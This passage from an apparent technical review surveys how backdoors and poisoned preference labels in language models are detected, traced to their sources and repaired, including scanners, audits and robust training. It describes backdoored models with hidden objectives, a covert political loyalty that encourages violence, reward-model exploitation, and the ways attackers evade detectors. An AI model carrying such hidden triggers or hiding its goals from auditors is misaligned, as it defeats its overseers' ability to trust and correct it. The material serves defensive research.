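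Khilar finalized the rules before inventing the test triggers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the program ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, each with about 360 million parameters. These models contained only six different triggers because Khilar trained several models with each one.

A related test checks only whether a backdoor exists. In a run with 50 suspects, it detected every backdoored model and flagged none of the six clean ones. But with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 39%.

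Two kinds of attacker defeated the method. One trained the model to keep the telltale measurement low, and the method failed on both triggers tested, although the backdoor worked as well as before. The other kept the backdoor out of the early layers and disguised the gap, and the method failed on all 16 models. Both attackers controlled the training process. Someone who can only corrupt preference labels doesn't, so these failures are less worrying for preference data than for a model downloaded from a stranger.

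But Khilar tested models that had learned their backdoors from example answers, not from preference data. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, and a rarer one might be harder to detect. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. The method also needs at least six clean models fine-tuned from the same base, which a developer can train but an outside auditor may not have. It cannot return a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

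### Scanning for internal signs of a backdoor

A scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 runs the suspect model but does not need a clean one for comparison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
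2. A program looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. The scanner places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the answers to simple prompts by more than a fixed threshold.

The score in the third step adds up three quantities, each multiplied by a constant and averaged over the prompts:

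L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-probability of the normal answer.

Attention determines how much weight a model gives earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the backdoored models, attention from the prompt's tokens to the trigger was weak, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable (lower in entropy) and the normal answer less likely. A real trigger should therefore have a low L.

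Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves.

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to repeat one hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Trained to write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

Finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is encouraging, but the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. A company that scans thousands of mostly clean models would need evidence that the rate is much lower before it could act on a flag.

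The search can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. How well inexact triggers worked varied a lot between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use further training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

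Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The claim by Bullwinkel and colleagues that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly true, because its last step classified the insecure-code models by counting security flaws. A developer worried about a model that promotes a brand would have to supply a different measure.

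All the backdoors came from fine-tuning on example text, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence on preference poisoning. In RLHF, the language model does not train on the poisoned pairs directly, so it has less opportunity to memorise and leak them. DPO does train the language model on the pairs, but it is unclear whether the model would leak them as readily as example text.

### Searching models poisoned through preference data

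The best-known planted triggers in preference data come from an attack that Rando and Tramèr published in 2023. After RLHF on the poisoned data, the language model behaved safely unless the prompt contained the trigger. The backdoor was "universal" because the same trigger made the model comply with harmful requests of any kind.

A competition tested whether defenders could find the triggers planted by this attack. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on poisoned feedback with a different trigger. Entrants had the weights and searched for a string that made each model's answers as harmful as possible, according to a reward model. The best entries came close to the effect of the planted triggers, but none surpassed it. Two of the leading teams narrowed the search by comparing the five models' token embeddings,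 the vectors that represent each token at the input, because the tokens in a trigger tended to have changed more in the model trained to respond to it. An auditor with a single suspect model would not have four others to compare it with. The entrants also knew that there was a trigger and what it did.

Results were worse in another contest from that period, the Trojan Detection Challenge, which used Pythia models. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches had a recall of only about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences.

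Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, returned to two of the 2024 competition's models with a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They trained a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts were unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should have learned the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then ran both models on 518 groups of ten new prompts and ranked the groups by

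s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(suspect's activity, copy's activity)),

where the sum runs over the layers. The score is zero if the two models' activity points in the same direction in every layer.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking on how well it placed the groups relevant to the backdoor in the top ten. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02, and the rankings for both competition models scored 0.68. The top groups mostly contained harmful requests, so they indicated the kind of behaviour that had been planted but not the trigger, an arbitrary string. The researchers acknowledge that any two chat models trained separately may differ in how they refuse harmful requests, and they have no formal way to tell such a difference from tampering.

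Prompts that contained the actual trigger stood out far more clearly, at 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor could include such prompts only after finding the trigger some other way. The method also only ranks groups, so some group will be at the top even when the model is clean. It therefore has no false positive rate until someone chooses a threshold and tests it on clean models.

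### Features that reverse a reward model's preference

If a developer uses RLHF, the backdoor should already exist in the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) examines a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on data with 10% poisoned examples, following Rando and Tramèr. Adding the trigger to the prompt reversed 92.5% of the preferences the model had got right on Anthropic's comparisons, and 96.9% of those it had got right on questions about factual truth.

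The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's activity and averaged each feature over the tokens of a response. For a pair with feature averages z⁺ and z⁻, they computed the differences

d = |z⁺ − z⁻|

and trained a small neural network to tell ordinary pairs from pairs whose preference had been reversed. They did the same with three unpoisoned reward models, where they reversed preferences by rewording the responses or adding phrases such as a warning that an answer might be harmful. These are the results for the trigger in the poisoned model.

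| Data | Accuracy, raw activity | Accuracy, features | AUC, raw activity | AUC, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic comparisons | 54.3% | 92.7% | 0.611 | 0.982 |
| Questions about truth | 88.7% | 99.3% | 0.961 | 1.000 |

The features help, but the network trained on pairs that already contained the trigger, so this is not a search for an unknown one. The experiments with new kinds of change were limited to one unpoisoned model and did not include a new trigger. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model reworded the responses, and from 93.9% to 83.1% when the added phrases were unfamiliar.

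Even a known trigger would be hard to flag reliably if it were rare. If the 92.7% accuracy reflected equal false-positive and false-negative rates, and one pair in 10,000 contained the trigger, only about 1 in 790 flags would be correct.

The method seems more useful once a developer has a few suspicious prompts. The researchers could highlight the trigger in a prompt by tracing the unusual features back to individual tokens. Suppressing 200 features restored the right preference in 95.1% of triggered pairs from Anthropic's comparisons while leaving 95.6% of ordinary preferences correct. However, a feature that responds to a trigger does not always control the model's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in language models that switched from English to French or German, but that suppressing the switch required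 different features.

A developer could search a reward model more directly by adding candidate words to prompts and counting reversed preferences. Scoring two responses to ten prompts for each of 50,000 words takes a million evaluations. A single-word trigger as strong as the one in this experiment would be obvious. Searching for a two-word trigger would mean testing up to 2.5 billion combinations, and a trigger that worked only on one topic might have no effect on the ten prompts.

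### Audits by questioning the model

Auditors who cannot identify a trigger may still discover a model's hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in reward models and gave it to four teams who did not know about the objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

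The successful teams combined searches of the data with interpretability tools and questioning the model. When the model gave an odd answer, they could search the data for documents that explained it. But the fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, so the comparison does not show how much the data alone contributed. The training documents also described the reward-model errors in plain language, whereas flipped preference labels would give a reader much less to find.

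Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a narrower target with less access. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models to encourage extreme, harmful actions on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and 1% of those about another politician.

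Auditors tried five techniques, each with 10 prompts and three answers per prompt. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty detected nothing in any model. Those who also knew that extreme views activated the behaviour detected nothing either. The techniques began to work only when the auditors knew the politician's name.

| Technique, with the politician known | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
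|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the loyalty directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Let the model write both sides of a conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Have the model continue raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Write the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The untrained versions of the models produced no false alarms after people had checked the flagged answers. But each cell covers only 30 answers, so where a cell shows zero, the true rate could still be as high as nearly 10%.

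Petri, an automated auditor, uses a language model to hold whole conversations with the model being tested. It did not reliably distinguish the loyal models from their untrained versions until it was given both the politician and the activating condition. Even then, people who read the transcripts found the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the loyal models and in 70% of those with the smallest untrained model, which was simply willing to help with harmful requests.

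An auditor could try many politicians and conditions and compare the results, but testing 200 possible beneficiaries under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 400,000 conversations. The experiment itself may also have made detection harder, since the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones that resembled the training data. Behaviour that seldom appears is harder to detect, though it also does less damage.

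Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person would need to read only a few flagged conversations to find one that openly encouraged political violence. How easy poisoned conversations are to find this way depends on how many there are and what they say. If 0.5% of conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 61% of the time. If the poisoning only flipped preference labels, there might be nothing alarming to read. The loyal models learned from example conversations, not preference labels, so the audits are not direct evidence about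 preference poisoning.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

The scanner and the search of the weights both look for a specific string. A semantic trigger depends on meaning, such as a topic, a political view or a date after a certain year. Many sentences can express it, so leaked training examples may share no distinctive phrase, and there may be no single token that stands out in the weights. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to get one of their own models, which had a semantic trigger, to leak training examples, and only one of 512 outputs was relevant.

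In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backwards from a known behaviour to its trigger. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the behaviour without the trigger, then compared these changes with sparse autoencoder features to find out what the trigger meant. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The auditor must also know the behaviour in advance, and someone looking for subtle poisoning usually does not.

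One weakness of a broad trigger is that similar prompts may partly set it off. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could guess the trigger without testing it. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might offer fewer clues. The models that Fu and colleagues trained on poisoned preference pairs had a similar weakness, reacting to years they had not seen in training.

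Triggers that combine two ordinary conditions are harder to find. Another model from Haselhorst and colleagues gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The ranking for this model scored 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the Harry Potter model. Matched prompts that change one feature at a time can also miss such a trigger, because neither condition has any effect alone. A developer with 500 features would have to test 124,750 pairs.

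These conditions also make the attack harder to carry out. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. The secret loyalty used about 60,000 examples and worked about 70% of the time, though it also involved a more complicated behaviour. An attacker who controls only a few hundred preference pairs may therefore need to choose something simpler.

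The trigger may not be in the data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot hero in the later *Terminator* films. In the first film, set in 1984, the robot is a killer. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, although neither that year nor those goals appeared in the training examples. It had connected the examples to a story it had learned in pretraining.

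Such a trigger does not appear in the training data, so it cannot be found directly by searching the data or by getting the model to reproduce training examples. Removing suspicious records would not work either, because each one is harmless by itself. SALVE, the method that turns a dataset into an instruction, might reveal which character the data describe, but someone would still have to think of testing the year. The experiment used example answers, and it is unclear whether preference labels could produce the same effect. Preference labels give an attacker less room to describe a character, especially if the attacker cannot write the responses.

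### What the undetectability theorems assume

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that even a good search may never find a backdoor. They considered a company that outsources training to a contractor and receives a finished model.

Their first result concerns auditors who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can create. The contractor adds a hidden check that changes the model's output if the input carries a valid signature. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one such input. If forgery is infeasible, then finding the backdoor by testing is also infeasible, however the auditor chooses the inputs.

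The second result also covers auditors who can read the weights, but only for certain simple networks built on randomly chosen features. The contractor tampers with the random numbers used to build the network. Telling the tampered network from one built honestly would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Khilar notes that later work extends such results to other networks, including some where even unlimited computing power would not help an auditor detect the tampering.

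In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied when it is possible to defend against backdoors. In their game, an attacker is given a random input as the trigger and must change a function's output on that input, while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. This is easier than finding the trigger without being given a candidate.

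With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way, and Θ is an unspecified constant factor. If that factor is 1 and ε is one in a million, the defender is right 99.9% of the time for d = 1,000 but can do no better than guess for d = 1,000,000. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the formula offers little reassurance about language models. A defender with limited computing power can succeed for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and for some others, but not for programs in general if a cryptographic assumption holds.

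Neither paper covers an attacker who controls only preference labels. Goldwasser and colleagues' contractor runs the training or chooses its random numbers, but a corrupt annotator controls neither. Christiano and colleagues' attacker can write any function that stays close to the original, while an annotator gets whatever function the developer's training produces. The annotator is therefore weaker than the attackers in the impossibility results. However, the guarantee for defenders requires the trigger to be chosen at random, and an annotator can choose it deliberately.

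In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers a rule that decides whether a prompt contains a trigger and that reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. Ordinary training has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples, correctly marked as triggering or not, can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker's own training also fails. The argument covers poisoned preference pairs when the whole process from reward model to language model is counted as the training.

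Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the trigger depended on a secret that training could learn, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem covers only triggers that the attacker uses on the same kinds of prompts as those in the training data. This excludes inductive backdoors and attackers who craft special texts for training. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggering prompts. Kaneko suggests getting these from red teaming or from investigating an incident, but accepts that they could be hard to obtain if the trigger is rare. A developer who has such examples could work out how far a known backdoor extends, but the theorem does not guarantee that any search will find the trigger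 without them.

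## Tracing a behavioural shift back to the labels

In the earlier context test, telling a model that the user lived in Germany raised its recommendations of one car brand by 12 percentage points more than it did in a reference model. To find out whether poisoned labels caused this extra shift, the developer has to change the training data, retrain the model and see whether the shift goes away.

### Other explanations for a shift

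The shift could come from another training stage, from honest labels or from chance, and each explanation predicts different results. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The shift appears after preference training on almost any data |
| Fine-tuning examples | The model shows the shift before preference training |
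| Ordinary annotator bias | Labels from unrelated suppliers all produce the shift |
| Unintended generalization | The shift persists after trusted annotators relabel the pairs |
| Random variation | The shift disappears when the developer trains again with another seed |
| Poisoned labels | The shift disappears without one source's labels |

Behaviour that dates from earlier training can look as if a later stage taught it. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and used several attribution methods to find the examples behind seven of its habits. Removing the most suspect 10% generally reduced these habits no more than removing a random 10%, except for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet the model said such things just as often after the filtering.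 Training on coding problems alone also brought out habits such as presenting both sides of an argument. They suspect that the model already had an assistant's character, which almost any further training would bring out. Their training run was small and used fine-tuning examples rather than preference data, so the results may not carry over to preference data.

Honest labels can also produce a harmful shift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases flattery when flattering answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, and traces those rewards to a form of annotator bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a cause that is even harder to see. No preference pair contained explicit flattery, but the trained model's flattery closely tracked the difference in flattery between the models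 that wrote the responses. The signal was spread throughout the dataset, so filtering failed unless it removed a large part of the data.

### Retraining without one source

The most direct test is to leave out one supplier, annotator group or time period, retrain, and repeat the same context test. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of the pairs, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the prompts and the scoring before retraining anything.
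2. Start from the checkpoint saved before preference training and train on all the data with five seeds.
3. Do the same without each supplier in turn, and once more without a random quarter of the pairs.
4. Run the context test on all 30 models.

The invented results below give the extra shift in percentage points, measured with 2,000 prompts in each context.

| Training data | Five seeds | Average |
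|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15, 9, 12, 14, 10 | 12.0 |
| Without a random quarter | 11, 14, 8, 12, 10 | 11.0 |
| Without supplier 1 | 13, 8, 11, 15, 10 | 11.4 |
| Without supplier 2 | 4, 1, 3, −1, 3 | 2.0 |
| Without supplier 3 | 9, 12, 6, 10, 8 | 9.0 |
| Without supplier 4 | 12, 15, 10, 13, 10 | 12.0 |

Within a row, the results have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The difference between two averages of five therefore has a standard error of 2.3 × √(2/5), or about 1.5 points. To keep the chance of falsely accusing any of the four suppliers at 5%, the developer should require a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, or 4 points, from the random-quarter row. Only supplier 2 passes that threshold, with a drop of 9 points. A developer who trained each version only once might have compared the 12 in the first row with the 6 in supplier 3's row and wrongly blamed supplier 3.

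With five seeds per row, a source's true effect must be a little over twice the standard deviation between seeds to have an 80% chance of being detected. With 20 seeds per row, an effect about as large as the standard deviation is enough.

The variation can be much larger than in this example. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering a nonsense word with another nonsense word. Three runs with identical settings produced the habit on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. With that much variation, a test with five seeds per row would reliably detect only effects of more than 60 percentage points. Comparing runs with the same seed may help. In an earlier, similar set-up, removing the answers that had earned the planted reward lowered the habit's rate by 35, 15 and 30 points on three seeds, while removing the same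 number of random answers changed nothing.

### From a supplier to the labels

Removing supplier 2's labels also removes its prompts and responses. If supplier 2 provided most of the German car questions, the shift could disappear because the model no longer learns about German cars. To test whether the labels were responsible, the developer can keep the texts, have trusted annotators relabel them, and retrain. If the shift goes away, the old labels caused it. If it remains, the responses may be the cause, as in the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, where the better answers carried the bias. Even if the labels caused the shift, the annotators could have misunderstood an instruction rather than sabotaged the data.

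Leaving out one source at a time can fail when several sources contain poison. If suppliers 2 and 3 each provided enough to produce the shift, removing either one would change little. The poison may also work only in combination, as in the reinforcement-learning experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. Cleaning either dataset would then remove the behaviour and make that dataset look like the sole cause. Developers can therefore also add each source to trusted data and see whether the shift appears. Rosser and Lee used a similar test for refusals, which returned when they added suspect examples to a training set made up only of coding problems.

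Once the developer suspects a supplier, the same test can narrow the search to particular annotators or weeks. Testing 100 annotators one by one with five seeds takes 500 training runs. Testing ten groups of ten, and then the ten members of the worst group, takes 100 runs, plus controls. The search works best when one annotator is responsible, because a conspirator who contributed a tenth of the poison may have too small an effect to detect alone.

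### Cheaper ways to find suspects

Influence scores can rank the pairs without retraining. The developer replaces the general validation loss with the observed behaviour, extending the use of targeted validation sets by Min and colleagues. In the car example, the target could be

B = (log-odds of recommending the brand to users in Germany) − (the same log-odds for other users).

A pair then scores highly if giving it more weight would widen the gap between the two groups, even if doing so would hardly affect average accuracy.

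The target should use answers the model actually gives. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted word in real answers with two targets, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Across three seeds, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.30 for a target built from the word's natural position in other answers, and −0.11 to 0.00 for one that put the word at the start of the reply. Nautiyal also ranked training steps by gradient size, ignoring the behaviour. This matched or beat the best targeted method on two of three seeds, so the targeted methods were partly finding steps with large updates. Both results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the problem with gradient size may not carry over to DPO.

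The best test on real preference data is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire. It studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model that began during DPO to comply with some harmful requests if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. For 150 prompts, the researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between harmful answers and refusals, then averaged the differences. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the preferred and rejected responses matched that average.

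They tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating DPO, then measured harmful answers to 120 other prompts taken from real conversations.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four suspect models | 84% |

Ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. Both alternatives did worse than the ranking at 30,000 pairs, but better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

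The source-level result needs more caution. Twenty models had written the responses, and four ranking methods each identified a different set of four models as responsible. The 84% reduction came from removing the set that worked best. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would also discard about 37% of the pairs, far more than 30,000. A developer can therefore use a ranking to find candidate sources to leave out, but still has to retrain and compare the result with removing the same amount of data at random.

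*Concept Influence* (2026) replaces individual test answers with a direction in the model's activity that represents a concept, so matches depend less on shared wording. Its simplest approximations run about 20 times faster.

Adding up the influence scores of a supplier's pairs gives only a rough estimate of the supplier's effect, because each score describes the effect of a very small change. In the earlier reward model with one parameter for length, the longer response won 620 of 1,000 pairs. If one supplier provided 250 of those wins, the summed scores predict that removing its pairs would lower the parameter by 0.40. Retraining without them would lower it by 0.52. The estimate is too low because each removal changes the effect of the next.

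Retraining a small proxy model takes less compute, but the proxy may not learn the same behaviour, so it is useful only if it first reproduces the shift. The smallest model that Sanderson and colleagues tested resisted an attack that compromised the larger ones, so a developer who used it as a proxy would have cleared the poisoned data.

### The records that make tracing possible

Leave-one-out tests require a record of where each pair came from. Useful records include:

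- the supplier and a stable pseudonym for the annotator;
- the time of the label and the version of the instructions and interface;
- the source of the prompt, and the model and version that wrote each response;
- the position of each response on the screen;
- every individual label, including any that a majority vote or later correction replaced.

The interface version matters because a software fault that stored the wrong side of the screen as the winner would look exactly like label flipping. Goodfire could test the response sources only because the OLMo data recorded them. Nautiyal's training logs contained hashes instead of text, so he could not examine the original answers and had to generate new ones.

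Rosser and Lee showed how valuable such records can be in a test where the bad source was known. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary ones, which made it give harmful answers on other topics too. They then tried different ways of choosing 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
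| No removal | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| A form of influence score | 12.2% |
| A probe of internal activity | 2.7% |
| A language-model judge | 0% |
| The recorded source | 0% |

The judge did as well as the record because risky advice, unlike a subtly flipped label, is easy to recognise by reading.

When a publisher merges datasets and drops these fields, the developer can still group pairs by topic or writing style, but a corrupt annotator's labels may be spread across every group. The publisher can anonymize the data and avoid this problem by giving each annotator a stable pseudonym, which keeps one person's labels together without revealing a name. Matching the pseudonym to payment or account records would then require a protected key. Using a new random identifier for each label protects privacy further but makes it impossible to group labels by annotator.

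### Training that tolerates random flips

If the source remains unknown, the developer can try to limit the damage from flipped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the training loss for labels that flip at random with a known probability ε below one half. Write L for the ordinary DPO loss with the recorded label and L′ for the loss with that label reversed. The corrected loss is

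[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

In the car example, the two losses were 0.37 and 1.17. With ε = 0.1, the corrected loss is 0.27 for the honest label and 1.27 for the flipped one. Since the honest label appears 90% of the time, the corrected loss averages 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 1.27 = 0.37, which equals the loss without noise.

Chowdhury and colleagues study simplified models with d parameters, trained on n preference pairs whose labels are randomly flipped at a rate ε. They prove that the shortfall from the best model is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). Flipping 10% of labels therefore multiplies the bound by 1.25, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 5. The proof assumes that flips are independent and that the data cover the relevant kinds of response well.

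An attacker breaks the first assumption by choosing which labels to flip. When response A wins a share m of the recorded comparisons, the corrected loss pushes the model's predicted probability that A wins towards (m − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table assumes that honest annotators prefer A 80% of the time and that the developer sets ε to 10%.

| Labels on this kind of pair | Recorded wins for A | Model's estimate |
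|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped at random | 74% | 80% |
| None flipped | 80% | 87.5% |
| All flipped | 20% | 12.5% |

Where the attacker has flipped every label, the correction makes the false preference stronger. This fits PoisonBench, where the method only slightly reduced a trigger's effect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that depends on the individual pair, but an attacker's flips may not follow the pattern the loss assumes.

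Yang and colleagues designed their removal and down-weighting methods for labels that an attacker chooses to flip. In simplified models with 30% of labels flipped, removal cut the distance to the clean model from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had flipped the pairs with the largest possible effect. Removal helped much less against a more targeted attack, cutting the distance from 0.130 to 0.118 when training with and without removal both included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With fewer flips, the methods' side effects could outweigh the damage they prevented. The methods' guarantee also fails if the developer underestimates the number of flips.

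### Training on separate partitions

A partition-based defence limits how much any one label can affect the final decision. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split Anthropic's comparisons into 20 parts and trained one model on each with DPO. The models then choose each token of the answer by vote.

In the worst case, changing one pair gives the attacker control of one model. That can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, reducing the lead by two. If V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the two leading tokens, k changed pairs cannot change the result when

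V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Changing any four pairs cannot overturn a vote of 15 to 5. This guarantee assumes that each pair affects only one model and that everything the models share, including the starting checkpoint, is clean. The table shows how often the guarantee protected the first token and the average number of tokens it protected from the start of an answer.

| Changed pairs | First token protected, OLMo-1B | First token protected, Gemma2-2B | Tokens protected, OLMo-1B | Tokens protected, Gemma2-2B |
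|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 86.3% | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 70.2% | 45.2% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 9.6% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A more complicated voting rule raised the protection at nine changed pairs to 62.0% and 42.4%. But with 20 models, this kind of guarantee can never cover more than nine changed pairs. To cover 1,000 poisoned labels in a set of 100,000, a developer would need at least 2,001 models, each trained on about 50 pairs. Running many models also takes much more computing time. In a separate experiment with 500 models, one answer took 150 seconds on a single processor instead of 0.3 seconds.

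Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of the pairs, following PoisonBench. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the 20 models together. The guarantee does not cover an attack that large. If the poison was spread evenly, about 10% of each model's training data was still poisoned, so part of the improvement may come from training each model on only a twentieth of the pairs.

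Provenance records could make the guarantee much more useful. If the developer puts all of an annotator's labels in the same part, that person can control only one vote, however many labels they corrupt. A vote of 15 to 5 would then be safe against four corrupt annotators instead of four corrupt pairs. This requires that one person cannot get several identifiers by opening several accounts.

### Confirming a repair

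After removing or relabelling the suspect data, the developer should retrain from the checkpoint before preference training. Training the compromised model further on clean data may only suppress the behaviour, and later poisoned data could then restore it. In a three-stage experiment by Sanderson and colleagues, an intermediate round of clean DPO largely prevented this, so further training sometimes works. However, the absence of the behaviour is weak evidence that the backdoor has gone.

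Repeating the original test can also make a repair look better than it is. Developers investigate the contexts with the largest measured shifts, and some of those shifts are large partly by chance. If the true shift was 6 points and the first test measured 12, a repair that changed nothing would appear to halve the shift. The developer should therefore test the repair with new prompts, and in contexts that nobody used to find the fault or choose which data to remove. These could include paraphrases of the trigger, neighbouring topics and unrelated contexts, ideally set aside before the investigation began. Goodfire found its suspect pairs with machine-written prompts and measured the repair on real ones, but its extra check with more varied formatting instructions used only ten prompts.

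The repaired model should fall within the range of clean models, not just score lower than before. In the example, the average shift without supplier 2 was 2 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 4. A developer who considers a 3-point shift harmful would need more seeds before accepting the repair. The final context test should also cover the model the company will release, since an average over five training runs can hide one bad run.

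A shift can also disappear because the repair damaged the model. One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to remove a habit of citing ethical theories, but the retrained model had failed to learn to act as an assistant. In Goodfire's experiments, swapping labels slightly lowered mathematics scores, and both swapping and removal slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Some of the swapped labels had favoured crude jokes over refusals. An annotator could reasonably have that preference, so the developer should also check whether the repair has removed honest preferences.
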